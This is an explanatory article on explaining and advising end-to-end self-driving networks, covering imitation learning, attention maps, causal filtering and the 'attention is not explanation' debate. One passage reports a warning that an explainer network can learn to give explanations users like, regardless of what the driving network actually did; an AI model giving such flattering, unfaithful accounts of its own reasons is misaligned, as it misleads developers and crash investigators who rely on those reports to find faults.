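# Explaining and advising self-driving car models: attention maps, stated reasons and human correction

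## What is an end-to-end driving network, and why ask it for reasons?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs driving commands, or a path for the car to follow, without hand-written rules in between. The conventional design divides that work among separate programs. One finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians in the picture, another predicts where the cars and pedestrians will move, a third plans a path, and the last steers. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives two reasons for moving away from this design: hand-made rules break down in unusual scenes, and a mistake in the first program spreads to the programs that depend on it.

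With the divided design, engineers can read what passes from one program to the next, so after a crash they can check whether the car detected the pedestrian. A single network has no such messages to read. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to make up for this by building driving networks that show which parts of the scene influenced a decision, give a reason for it in words, or accept advice from a person.

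### Learning to drive by imitation

Imitation learning starts with a recording. A person drives, cameras film the road, and a computer stores the steering angle and often the speed at each moment. Each image, together with what the driver did at that instant, becomes one training example. The network begins as a large set of arbitrary numbers, its weights, and computes a steering command from the image. A training program compares that command with the driver's, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference, and goes on to the next example. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe this as supervised learning over pairs of observations and actions; another common name is behavioural cloning. A typical quantity to minimise over N images is the mean squared error,

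$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-\hat{u}_i)^2$$

where $u_i$ is the driver's steering command and $\hat{u}_i$ the network's. Nothing in the formula mentions a lane, a traffic light or a pedestrian. The network comes to respond to such things only if that brings its steering closer to the driver's.

End-to-end driving networks begin with ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. As Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* (1989), it took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser picture from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 directions. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images for which the correct curve was known, so it did not yet imitate a human driver. After half an hour of training, it followed roads about as well as a system that colleagues had spent many months programming, though the van moved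 at only half a metre per second.

Soon after, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) described a version that learned to imitate a human driver's steering in under five minutes. A persistent problem with imitation is that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road and so never shows how to get back to it. As *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes, Pomerleau addressed this by shifting each image sideways in software to make 14 extra views and correcting the steering target for each.

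Nvidia, the chipmaker, later tried the approach with far more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 weights on the lane-keeping stretches of about 72 hours of human driving. Cameras to the left and right supplied off-centre views, and for each view the network learned the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The network steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

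The newest kind of network is the vision-language-action model, or driving VLA. It starts from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, and adds a part that produces driving actions. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$a_t = H(F(x\mid\theta))$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs (images, the car's own motion, sometimes an instruction in words), $F$ for the vision-language model with weights $\theta$, and $H$ for the part that turns its output into an action. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which comes in sizes up to 7 billion weights, handles four things as one sequence: the images, the car's recent motion, a piece of written reasoning, and a path for roughly the next six seconds at ten points per second. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds. The written part is the reasoning trace. Because it precedes the path, the path can draw on it, but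 the order alone does not settle whether it does.

### Why the network offers no readable reasons

Inspecting an end-to-end network's activations only partly explains its steering. Bojarski and colleagues plotted the activity of their network's first two layers and saw the outline of an unpaved road, but mostly noise for a picture of a forest. This showed that the network had learned to detect road edges without being taught what they look like, but not what else influenced the steering. The group had designed the last layers to act as the controller, yet reported no clean break between the layers that extract features and those that steer. Nvidia's follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), repeats the point. Kim and colleagues describe such a network as having no labelled states, with its information about the scene spread over many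 activations.

The designers knowingly accepted this drawback. Bojarski and colleagues argued that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because people find them easy to interpret, and that a network without those steps should eventually drive better.

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017), the first paper in the Berkeley work, names passengers, insurance companies, law enforcement and developers as groups that could use the reasons that an end-to-end network leaves out. These groups do not all want the same thing.

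Passengers mostly want to know what the car is trying to do. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) collected human explanations of short driving clips and had people rate them. People were more satisfied with explanations that gave the car a purpose than with explanations from a prompt that discouraged talk of purposes, and it made no difference whether they thought a human or a computer was driving. Developers need enough technical detail to find a fault and change the model. Insurers and lawmakers want an accurate estimate of risk, according to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Crash investigators need to know whether a bad decision by the car caused the accident. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) connects the need for explanations with the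 problem that, after a crash, nobody can say whether the person or the machine was responsible, or who should compensate the injured.

A satisfying story may be all that the passenger asks for. To the investigator it is worthless, or worse, unless it is true.

### Four words for explanations

Suppose a car brakes as it nears a junction in the rain. The light ahead is red. Suppose also that the wet road caused the network to brake, and that it would have braked just as hard at a green light. (The case adapts an example from Gomes and colleagues.)

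Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a red light, but its network was responding to the wet road. "The car braked because the light was red" is a *plausible* explanation, meaning that it sounds right to a person, but it is false. "The car braked because the road was wet" is a *faithful* explanation, meaning that it is true of the computation that produced the braking. The passenger may find it odd, but the developer learns from it that the car has a fault and may not stop at a red light on a dry day.

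The other distinction is between *rationalizations* and *introspective* explanations. A rationalization is made up to fit the behaviour without access to what caused it, while an introspective explanation is generated from the controller's internal state. Suppose a car brakes near a red light, largely because the road is wet, and a second network writes the explanation. If that network receives only the video and the fact that the car braked, it will write what people usually say about cars that brake near red lights. If it also receives the controller's internal state, it has a chance of mentioning the wet road.

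The two distinctions do not line up exactly. If the red light had caused the braking, the rationalization would have been faithful by luck. An introspective explanation can also be wrong, if the writer network does not use the state it receives or if that part of the state did not affect the braking. Kim and colleagues say that introspective explanations represent causal relationships, and so help people accept the car, predict what it will do and communicate with it, whereas rationalizations help mainly with acceptance. Their claim needs to be tested in each case, because a network can have access to the cause of an action without reporting it.

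Training also tends to favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. Gomes and colleagues warn that an explainer network can learn which answers users like and give those, whatever the driving network did. The training data add to the problem. Kim and colleagues built their dataset by asking people to watch driving videos and explain the driver's actions from the viewpoint of a driving instructor. They concede that the resulting sentences are often rationalizations themselves, and that no one can collect a controller's own true account of its reasons to train on. Plausible explanations are easy to gather and score against human ones, but establishing that an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the network.

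### Why low error is not enough

It is tempting to think that a network which drives like a person must be using the evidence that a person uses. Developers measure the likeness in two main ways. For steering they use the mean absolute error, the average gap in degrees between the network's steering angle and the driver's. For planned paths they use the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of the two trajectories:

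$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert p_j-\hat{p}_j\rVert$$

Kim and Canny tested a network of Nvidia's 2016 design on unseen video from Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, and measured a mean absolute error of 2.54 degrees in steering angle. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) tested a network of the same type on predicting the car's path as six points over three seconds. The network's median average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the predicted and actual points, was 2.36 metres.

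Both numbers measure how far the output was from the human's, but not how the network produced it. On ordinary roads, many different ways of producing an output give the same result. A pedestrian on a crossing is usually at a junction, and often at a red light, so a network that brakes for the light alone will match the driver nearly every time but fail when someone steps out where there is no light. Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) report this pattern in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*. Their imitation-trained models gave too little attention to pedestrians because stop lights and intersections predicted the driver's behaviour better.

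Pomerleau had met a small version of this problem with ALVINN. One of the network's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always agree, so the network could have scored well on that output by copying the input and ignoring the picture. To prevent this, Pomerleau fed that input random values early in training. In a separate test, he replaced the range-finder picture with a constant one that showed no obstacles. The van drove as well as before, so its good driving on a clear path had not shown that the network needed the range finder.

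The speedometer is a present-day counterpart. When Kim and colleagues gave their best 2020 model the car's current speed as an extra input, its median ADE fell from 1.93 to 0.65 metres. Current speed carries no direct information about lights or pedestrians. It mostly shows what the car is already doing, and cars mostly keep doing the same thing over three seconds, so a model can achieve a low ADE in large part by predicting that the car will continue as it is.

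Averages also hide rare errors. If a network is off by 30 degrees in one frame out of a thousand, that frame adds only 0.03 degrees to the mean absolute error, even if a child is in front of the car at that moment.

The 2020 paper also directly compares which parts of the scene two networks weighted most, using attention maps (images showing how much weight a network gives each region of the scene). The older network gave most weight to buildings, road and sky, and the newer one to the road, the car's own bonnet and the areas where pedestrians walk. Without speed input, their median errors were 2.22 and 1.93 metres, with widely overlapping spreads. Attention weights are only partial evidence of what a network uses, but they showed a large difference that the error figures did not reveal.

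Even a perfect imitation score would be an indirect measure. *Alpamayo-R1* describes copying the expert as a proxy for the real target, which is what the expert was trying to achieve.

### Why explaining and advising belong together

If imitation teaches a network shallow cues, one remedy is to tell it what it missed, which is the second half of the Berkeley programme. Kim and colleagues (2019) use "advice" to mean high-level language about how to drive and what to attend to, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing". They distinguish advice from a command that the car must obey, because a passenger may not be watching the road closely enough to give orders safely. The network uses the advice together with what the cameras show.

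People need explanations both before and after they advise a car. Beforehand, they need to know what it did wrong. If a car brakes because the road is wet but gives a red light as its reason, the passenger won't see anything to correct. Afterwards, they need evidence that the advice had an effect, because the car might have slowed down anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore call explainability a key requirement of an advisable model, since showing the controller's internal state serves as an acknowledgement that the system is following the advice. In the 2019 design, this evidence comes from the attention map, which should shift towards the pedestrians once someone has mentioned them. The map has to be faithful to be useful, because a map that shifted while the driving stayed the same would reassure the adviser for no reason. The group's 2021 summary paper, *Towards Explainable and Advisable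 Model for Self-driving Cars*, includes both aims in its title.

Part of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, whose explainable AI programme the 2020 paper acknowledges. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes a four-year effort that began in May 2017, with 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an early overview by Gunning (2017), lists Trevor Darrell as head of the Berkeley team and John Canny and Zeynep Akata as members, all three co-authors of the driving papers, and gives vehicle control as a candidate test problem. The programme framed its aims as questions a user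 might ask a machine, starting with "Why did you do that?" and ending with "How do I correct an error?" It judged explanations mainly by user satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust, and counted correctability as "extra credit".

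## How does an attention map show what a steering decision drew on?

An attention map is drawn over the camera image and shows the weight that a layer inside the driving network gives to each region. The layer multiplies each region's data by its weight before passing it to the part of the network that steers, so data from a region with almost no weight is reduced to almost nothing. The weights are part of the network's computation, unlike the activity plots that Nvidia's engineers made of their finished network.

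### From image to steering command

Kim and Canny first shrink each video frame to 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers then turn the frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells by sliding small filters over the picture and recording how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each of the 200 cells holds a feature vector, 64 numbers that describe that part of the image. The numbers have no labels because training determines what they represent. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, but the filters overlap, so its numbers also depend on the surrounding pixels. Kim and Canny left out max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, because it discards information about where that response occurred.

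A small network, $f_{\text{attn}}$, then scores every cell. It receives the cell's feature vector $x_{t,i}$ and a memory $h_{t-1}$ of the previous frames, which comes from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of network that passes information along from one moment to the next. The same patch of road can therefore score differently depending on what came before. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

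$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

Here $s_{t,i}=f_{\text{attn}}(x_{t,i},h_{t-1})$ is the score of cell $i$ in frame $t$, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is its weight, and $L$ is the number of cells, 200. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. With only four cells, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the arithmetic is:

| Cell | Score | Exponential of the score | Weight |
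|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Each weight is a share of a fixed total, so one cell can gain weight only if others lose it. Adding five to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged. The attention is called "soft" because no weight ever reaches zero, so even the lowest-scoring cell contributes something. A "hard" version would pick some cells and drop the rest, but ordinary training by small adjustments does not work on an all-or-nothing choice.

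The network next multiplies each feature vector by its weight. Earlier attention models added the weighted vectors together, which would leave 64 numbers for the whole image. Kim and Canny kept the vectors separate, for a total of 12,800 numbers, because adding them tends to remove spatial information.

The four-cell example shows why keeping the cells separate matters for steering. Suppose the cells run from left to right across the road, and each holds a single number for how strongly it shows a lane line: 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.61, 0.11, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.72. If the scene is mirrored so that the line is on the right, the scores and weights move with it, the weighted values become 0, 0, 0.11 and 0.61, and the sum is still 0.72. A controller that received only the sum would have trouble telling a line on the left from one on the right. Kim and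 Canny write that keeping the cells separate improved accuracy significantly, although their results table has no summed version to compare with.

From the weighted cells and the LSTM's memory, a last small network predicts the inverse turning radius, one divided by the radius of the curve the car should follow. On a straight road the radius is infinite and its inverse is simply zero, which is easier to predict. The inverse radius $u_t$ also describes the road curve independently of the car. To get a steering angle for a particular vehicle, Kim and Canny use

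$$\theta_t=u_t\,d_w K_s(1+K_{\text{slip}}v_t^2)$$

where $d_w$ is the distance between the axles, $K_s$ the ratio between turning the steering wheel and turning the road wheels, $K_{\text{slip}}$ a correction for slip against the road surface, and $v_t$ the speed.

### The loss and its penalty

Nobody tells the network where to put its weights. They change during training only because some weightings bring the predicted curve closer to the driver's. Kim and Canny train on runs of $T=20$ frames and minimise

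$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|u_t-\hat{u}_t|+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Bigl(1-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{t,i}\Bigr)$$

The first term is the steering error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty meant to make the network spread its attention over more of the image during a run.

As printed, the penalty cannot do that. The weights in each frame sum to one, so over 20 frames they sum to 20 however the network distributes them, and the second sum is always 200 − 20 = 180. A constant has no effect on training. The image-captioning method from which Kim and Canny took the idea squares each bracket, which makes the penalty work. With the square, the sum is 560 if all the weight stays on one cell for 20 frames and 162 if the weight is shared equally among the cells. The published maps do become wider as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 10 to 20, so the formula in the paper probably omits the square by mistake.

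### What attention cost in accuracy

An attention layer restricts what reaches the controller, so it could make the driving worse. Kim and Canny tested this on about 16 hours of video from Comma.ai, the online school Udacity, and a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE). The table gives the mean absolute error in steering angle, in degrees, on video not used to train the networks.

| Dataset | Nvidia-style network | With LSTM, no attention | With attention (λ = 0, 10, 20) |
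|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai, 7 hours, highway and urban | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.52, 2.56, 2.44 |
| HCE, 1 hour, highway | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18, 1.25, 1.20 |
| Udacity, 8 hours, urban | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15, 4.17, 4.19 |

Compared with the plain network, attention changed the error by at most a tenth of a degree. The error fell on HCE, rose slightly on Udacity and moved in both directions on Comma.ai. These differences are too small to call an improvement or a loss, since the errors had standard deviations of about 1.6 to 5 degrees. Kim and Canny claim only that attention does not degrade control, and the table supports that. The middle column is a better comparison for isolating the effect of attention, because that network has the same LSTM. In that comparison, attention makes much difference only on the hour of HCE driving.

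The finding that attention did not reduce accuracy is limited, because all the networks did much worse on unfamiliar roads. On Comma.ai, their errors on their own training video were under half a degree, about a fifth of their errors on new video. Kim and Canny also removed every frame in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second. The network only steers, so its maps can help explain why the car bore left but not why it braked.

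### What the 2017 maps highlighted

To display the weights, Kim and Canny enlarge the 10 by 20 grid eightfold, smooth it with a Gaussian blur and lay it over the frame in colour. The highlighted areas include lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, which human drivers also rely on. They also include trees and bushes. Kim and Canny explain that the attention layer must pass along anything that might be a road sign or another vehicle, so that later layers can rule it out. They compare this to a person noticing something at the edge of vision and then turning to see what it is.

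This explanation is sensible, but it makes the map harder to interpret. A bright patch may mark something that changed the steering, or something the network processed without changing the steering.

An attention map can also mislead because it shows only the weights, while the controller receives each weight multiplied by its feature value. A cell with a weight of 0.08 and a feature value of 10 contributes 0.8, more than a cell with a weight of 0.61 and a value of 1, even though the map would show the second cell as much brighter. The steering prediction also uses the LSTM's memory, so some of what it draws on may come from earlier frames and be missing from the current map. Kim and Canny therefore added a second stage, causal filtering, which hides the highlighted regions one at a time to test which ones matter to the prediction. They had no recordings of drivers' eye movements, so they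 left open whether the maps match where people look.

### Waymo's repair: a narrower passage

The simple design did not transfer well to a more capable network. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) added plain attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network from the robotaxi company Waymo, and got maps that they call "vague and verbose". The attention spread over nearly everything that might matter in the scene. The network also became less accurate, with a higher average displacement error and a higher error at the last of the ten predicted positions.

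ChauffeurNet does not take in camera images. Separate perception software first draws the surroundings from above, in a square 80 metres across, with separate channels for lanes, speed limits, the planned route, traffic lights and other road users. Kim and Bansal used this separation. They gave the network the road map and similar background through a side branch, and forced everything else through a narrow passage, the bottleneck:

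$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{l} g([a_i;v_i])$$

Here $a_i$ is the weighted feature vector of cell $i$, $v_i$ is a code for the cell's position, $g$ is a small network, and $z$ is the single output vector. Since $z$ can hold only part of the information in 2,500 cells, training favours weights that keep the information useful for the path. Summing discards location, which is why the 2017 model didn't sum, so the position code has to carry that information.

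Kim and Bansal also changed how the network scores a cell, so that the score depends on the cell's wider surroundings. A running pedestrian matters more if there is a crosswalk in front of them, and a score based on only one cell would not reflect that.

They used entropy, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log\alpha_i$, to measure how concentrated the maps were. The four-cell example has an entropy of 1.05. Four equal weights would give 1.39, and all the weight on one cell would give zero. The bottleneck gave much lower entropy than plain attention and slightly lower position errors than the original ChauffeurNet. Adding the position code made the maps more concentrated but the predictions slightly worse.

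The new maps highlighted stop signs, crosswalks and cars ahead when the car was slowing, the edges of the road on bends, and parked vehicles where a street narrowed. They also changed in sensible ways when the scene was edited. In one selected example, removing the other vehicles moved the attention to a stop sign, and in another, turning a red light green moved it to the vehicles ahead. Kim and Bansal also show failures, such as junctions where the map gave little weight to the oncoming lanes. They say that either the driving network missed the lanes or the map failed to show what the network did, and the map alone cannot show which.

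Kim and Bansal's network receives the road map through a side branch that bypasses attention, so it may have used a bend in the lane even if the bend is dark on the attention map. They criticise an earlier model with attention over objects for a similar problem. That model also received the whole scene by another route, so its explanations might not represent what caused its behaviour.

### The Berkeley repair: whole objects

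Kim and Bansal considered their split infeasible for camera images, where a lane line, a shadow and a bumper can share the same few pixels. Kim and colleagues proposed a different fix for camera-based driving in their 2020 paper. They attributed the blur to the coarse grid and the Gaussian enlargement, which together make it hard to tell which object a bright patch belongs to.

The object-centric encoder starts from DeepLab v3, a network already trained to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. DeepLab v3 produces a finer grid of 18 by 32 cells, each holding a feature vector of 256 numbers. A second pretrained network, Mask R-CNN, outlines the individual objects. The encoder then averages the feature vectors inside each outline and assigns that average to every cell of the object.

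Cells with equal vectors receive equal scores and therefore equal weights, so the attention spreads evenly over the object. If the first two cells of the four-cell example belong to one car and their shared vector scores 1.5, the weights become 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09. The map then shows the car as one evenly bright region instead of a bright cell next to a dimmer one.

Adding the encoder to an otherwise similar model reduced the median average displacement error from 2.14 to 1.93 metres. When the model also received the car's speed, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65 metres. Without speed, the easiest cases did not improve, as the 25th-percentile error rose from 0.93 to 1.03 metres, but the 75th-percentile error fell from 4.57 to 4.26 metres.

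Kim and colleagues compared the new maps with those of the 2017 design by adding up the attention on each type of region. They found more attention on the road, the car's own bonnet, pedestrian areas, other cars, lane markings and snow, and less on buildings, sky and vegetation.

Part of each region's total reflects its size, since a large region such as the road collects more weight than a small one that is equally bright on the map. Size does not explain the fall in attention to buildings and sky, which take up the same share of the picture for both models. The attention on the bonnet is more surprising, because the bonnet looks much the same in every frame and can contribute little to a decision. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so some of the weight may collect there because it does no harm.

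The encoder may not account for all of the shift, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways, including a part that gives the controller instructions in words. The neat outlines come from Mask R-CNN, regardless of what the controller does with the car inside them. They make a map more plausible, since a person can see at once which object it marks, but they don't make it more faithful.

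### Attention in transformer-based planners

Most current driving models are transformers, networks in which nearly every layer uses attention. A transformer cuts its input into units called tokens, which may be image patches, detected vehicles or words. In each layer a token computes a score for every token it can draw on, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the token takes in a mixture of the others' contents in those proportions. The score is usually

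$$z_{q,j}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_q\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_q$, the query, is a list of $d$ numbers computed from the receiving token, and $\mathbf{k}_j$, the key, is one computed from the token it draws on. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in what researchers call heads, and every head has its own weights.

The 2017 network produced one set of 200 weights per frame. *VLG-Drive* (2026), a planner that predicts eight future positions at half-second intervals, has three decoder layers with eight heads each. Each position has its own query, so the planner produces 192 sets of weights over the scene. Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's driving VLA, has 36 layers with 28 query heads in each, which produce 1,008 sets for each token that attends to others.

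Attention maps from different parts of the same planner can differ. In *MOJITO* (2026), the planner's first block attends to the drivable road ahead, the middle blocks to large objects and roadside obstacles, and the last blocks to both in finer detail. Even these maps are averages over eight future positions. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) compares a planner's scorer, which rates candidate paths, with its refiner, which adjusts them. The scorer's attention has narrow peaks, while the refiner's covers broad areas around road users. The paper cautions that its maps show "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions".

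Attention maps are also harder to interpret when a model has many layers. After the first layer, the token for a patch of pavement already contains some information from the tokens around it, so a high weight on that token in layer 20 may have little to do with the pavement. Each layer also adds its result to the token's previous contents, so information can reach later layers without going through that layer's attention.

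Anyone who wants a single map must therefore choose a rule for combining the weights, and the resulting map depends on that rule. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared three rules on PlanT 2.0, a planner with eight layers of eight attention heads that takes a list of nearby objects and a road map as input instead of camera images. The first rule averages the weights from the heads in the last layer. The second adds up the weights from all 64 heads. The third, called rollout, multiplies the layers' weights together in order, accounting for information that bypasses each layer. To find out which objects mattered, they deleted each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

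The widely used last-layer rule was worst at both finding relevant objects and leaving out irrelevant ones. Summing found more of the relevant objects than rollout but raised more false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, summing found the relevant object in 98.3% of the single-lane straight-road scenes that had one. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found only about 48% of them.

In one scene, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes and the method flagged only the one in the car's own lane. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this focus on its own lane from the expert program it imitates, which sets its speed by the vehicle directly ahead. At a stricter setting, when summing flagged a single object on a single-lane straight road, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. The cut-off for relevance is high enough that an object that slowed the car by one metre per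 second would count as irrelevant, so some of these false alarms may be objects that influenced the car only weakly.

Layers also differ in how much they affect the path, so a map that counted them all equally would greatly overstate the effect of the early ones. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) added 4 to Alpamayo-R1's attention scores for the image tokens showing a vehicle ahead. In the four-cell example, the same addition would raise the third cell's weight from 0.08 to 0.83. Adding 4 in the first eight layers moved the planned path by 2.0 centimetres on average, compared with 16.7 centimetres in the last eight and 67.6 centimetres in all 36.

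These figures come from five synthetic clips, and Nagendra Prasad and colleagues did not try boosting an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the picture, so the path may have been responding to the disturbance more than to that vehicle. The late layers strongly affected the path, yet last-layer maps did poorly in PlanT, a different model. These results are compatible because by the last layers the tokens have mixed so thoroughly that a weight can have a large effect on the path without revealing which object it stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) look for recognisable features, such as a response to a red light, in the attention layers' outputs rather than in the weights.

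## Do the highlighted regions really drive the steering?

Causal filtering, the second stage that Kim and Canny added to check their attention maps, removed more than half of the highlighted regions.

### Causal filtering, step by step

The filter first has to cut the map into separate regions, because an enlarged and blurred attention map has no outlines. It works as follows:

1. A program scatters 500 points at random over the image, more densely where the map is brighter. A patch with a tenth of the total brightness gets about 50 points. Each point also carries the time of its frame, so a car that stays in view produces one cloud of points across several frames.
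2. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups points that lie close together and discards isolated points as noise. Kim and Canny call the resulting regions blobs.
3. For each cluster in each frame, the program draws a convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the points.
4. It sets every pixel inside one hull to zero, which makes the region black, and runs the network on the altered image.
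5. If the prediction gets worse, the blob stays on the map. Otherwise the program deletes it.

In this sense, 62% of the blobs were spurious on the Comma.ai video and 58% on the HCE highway video. Kim and Canny conclude that filtering makes the maps simpler and more accurate.

The maps certainly become simpler, but the percentages count blobs regardless of size or brightness, so 62% of the blobs may hold much less than 62% of the attention. Kim and Canny also give no cut-off for how much worse the prediction must get, and more blobs would count as spurious under a stricter one.

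### What the filter can get wrong

The filter measures error against the human driver, so it can delete regions that change the network's output. Suppose the driver steered 4 degrees to the left and the network predicted 2 degrees, an error of 2. If blacking out a guardrail moves the prediction to 6 degrees, the output triples but the error is still 2, so the filter deletes the guardrail from the map. If the prediction moves to 4 degrees instead, the error disappears, and the filter again deletes the guardrail. In that case the guardrail was misleading the network, which makes it the kind of region a developer looking for faults most needs to see.

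Kim and Canny also describe the test in two ways, which amount to different experiments. In the introduction, they set a blob's attention weights to zero and look at the effect on the network's output. In the method section, they set its pixels to zero and look at the loss of accuracy, and the results refer back to this version. Zeroing the weights leaves the image intact, and the neighbouring cells still carry some information about the hidden region. Zeroing the pixels makes the network recompute everything, including the attention weights, so a change in steering may partly come from attention moving elsewhere.

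Black patches also cause a problem because no training image contains a black polygon on the road, so the network may respond to the patch's sharp edges as it would to a dark vehicle or a shadow. The prediction then gets worse even if the hidden region had no effect on the steering, and the filter keeps a blob it should have deleted.

The filter makes the opposite mistake when one region can substitute for another. Suppose a network can keep its lane by following either the left or the right lane line. Hiding either line alone doesn't change the steering, because the network can still follow the other, so the filter deletes both from the map. If both were hidden at once, though, the network would have nothing to follow.

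Some of these flaws delete real influences and others keep false ones, so the true share of spurious blobs could be higher or lower than 62%.

### Can an unhighlighted region matter?

Causal filtering tests only regions the map already highlights. A faint region attracts few points, so it may never form a cluster, and without a cluster it is not tested. Kim and Canny justify this by saying that unattended areas did not affect the output because the attention layer masked them out. Their design does not support that claim, because every cell passes something on, as the four-cell example showed, and a dark cell with large features can contribute more than a bright one.

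The cells also draw on heavily overlapping parts of the image. Kim and Canny use the five convolutional layers of Nvidia's steering network, three with filters 5 pixels wide that halve the resolution and two with filters 3 cells wide. After these layers, each cell depends on a square 61 pixels wide, in an image only 80 pixels high. The centre of the square usually has the most influence, but part of the value of a bright cell over the road may still come from a sign or a kerb well outside the bright patch. Information can also bypass the attention layer, because the network sets up its memory at the start of a run from an unweighted average of all 200 cells.

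Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found such misses in PlanT 2.0, though this planner receives a list of objects instead of an image. In one intersection scene, attention highlighted the vehicle directly ahead, which was leaving the junction and did not affect the plan. It missed a vehicle crossing the car's path, even though removing that vehicle changed the plan. In intersection scenes with one relevant object, the method that summed all the attention weights missed that object about 15% of the time at its most sensitive setting.

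Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test deletes objects from a list instead of covering parts of an image with black patches. But PlanT's plan also depends slightly on the order of the list. They therefore measured how much reordering alone changed the plan, and counted an object as relevant only if deleting it had a larger effect than 99% of those changes. This gave them their cut-offs of 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres.

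### "Attention is not explanation"

Language researchers had a similar argument, which began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks used a recurrent layer to read each text in both directions, then attention to weight the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

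To test whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the output moved. They also computed gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. They then compared the three rankings of words using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion. On one set of newsgroup posts, it scored only about 0.1 against each. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

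In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention weights had a correlation of about 0.65 with gradients on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because by the time it assigns a weight to a word, that word's features already contain information from the rest of the text. The overlapping cells in a driving network raise the same problem.

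For the other test, they shuffled the attention weights 100 times and left everything else in the network unchanged. In many cases the output barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the network's verdict was the same. One exception was a network that recognised diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. It relied on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

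Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and deletion but objected to the substitute weights. They argued that the parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand for one text do not show that any working network would produce such weights. They added that a second possible explanation does not make the original one false.

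Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. One freezes the attention weights so that every word counts equally. On two news datasets this hardly lowered accuracy, so they dropped those datasets, because attention cannot explain much where the network does not need it. Another test trains the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. A third trains a new network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such network reached the same accuracy as the original with clearly different weights.

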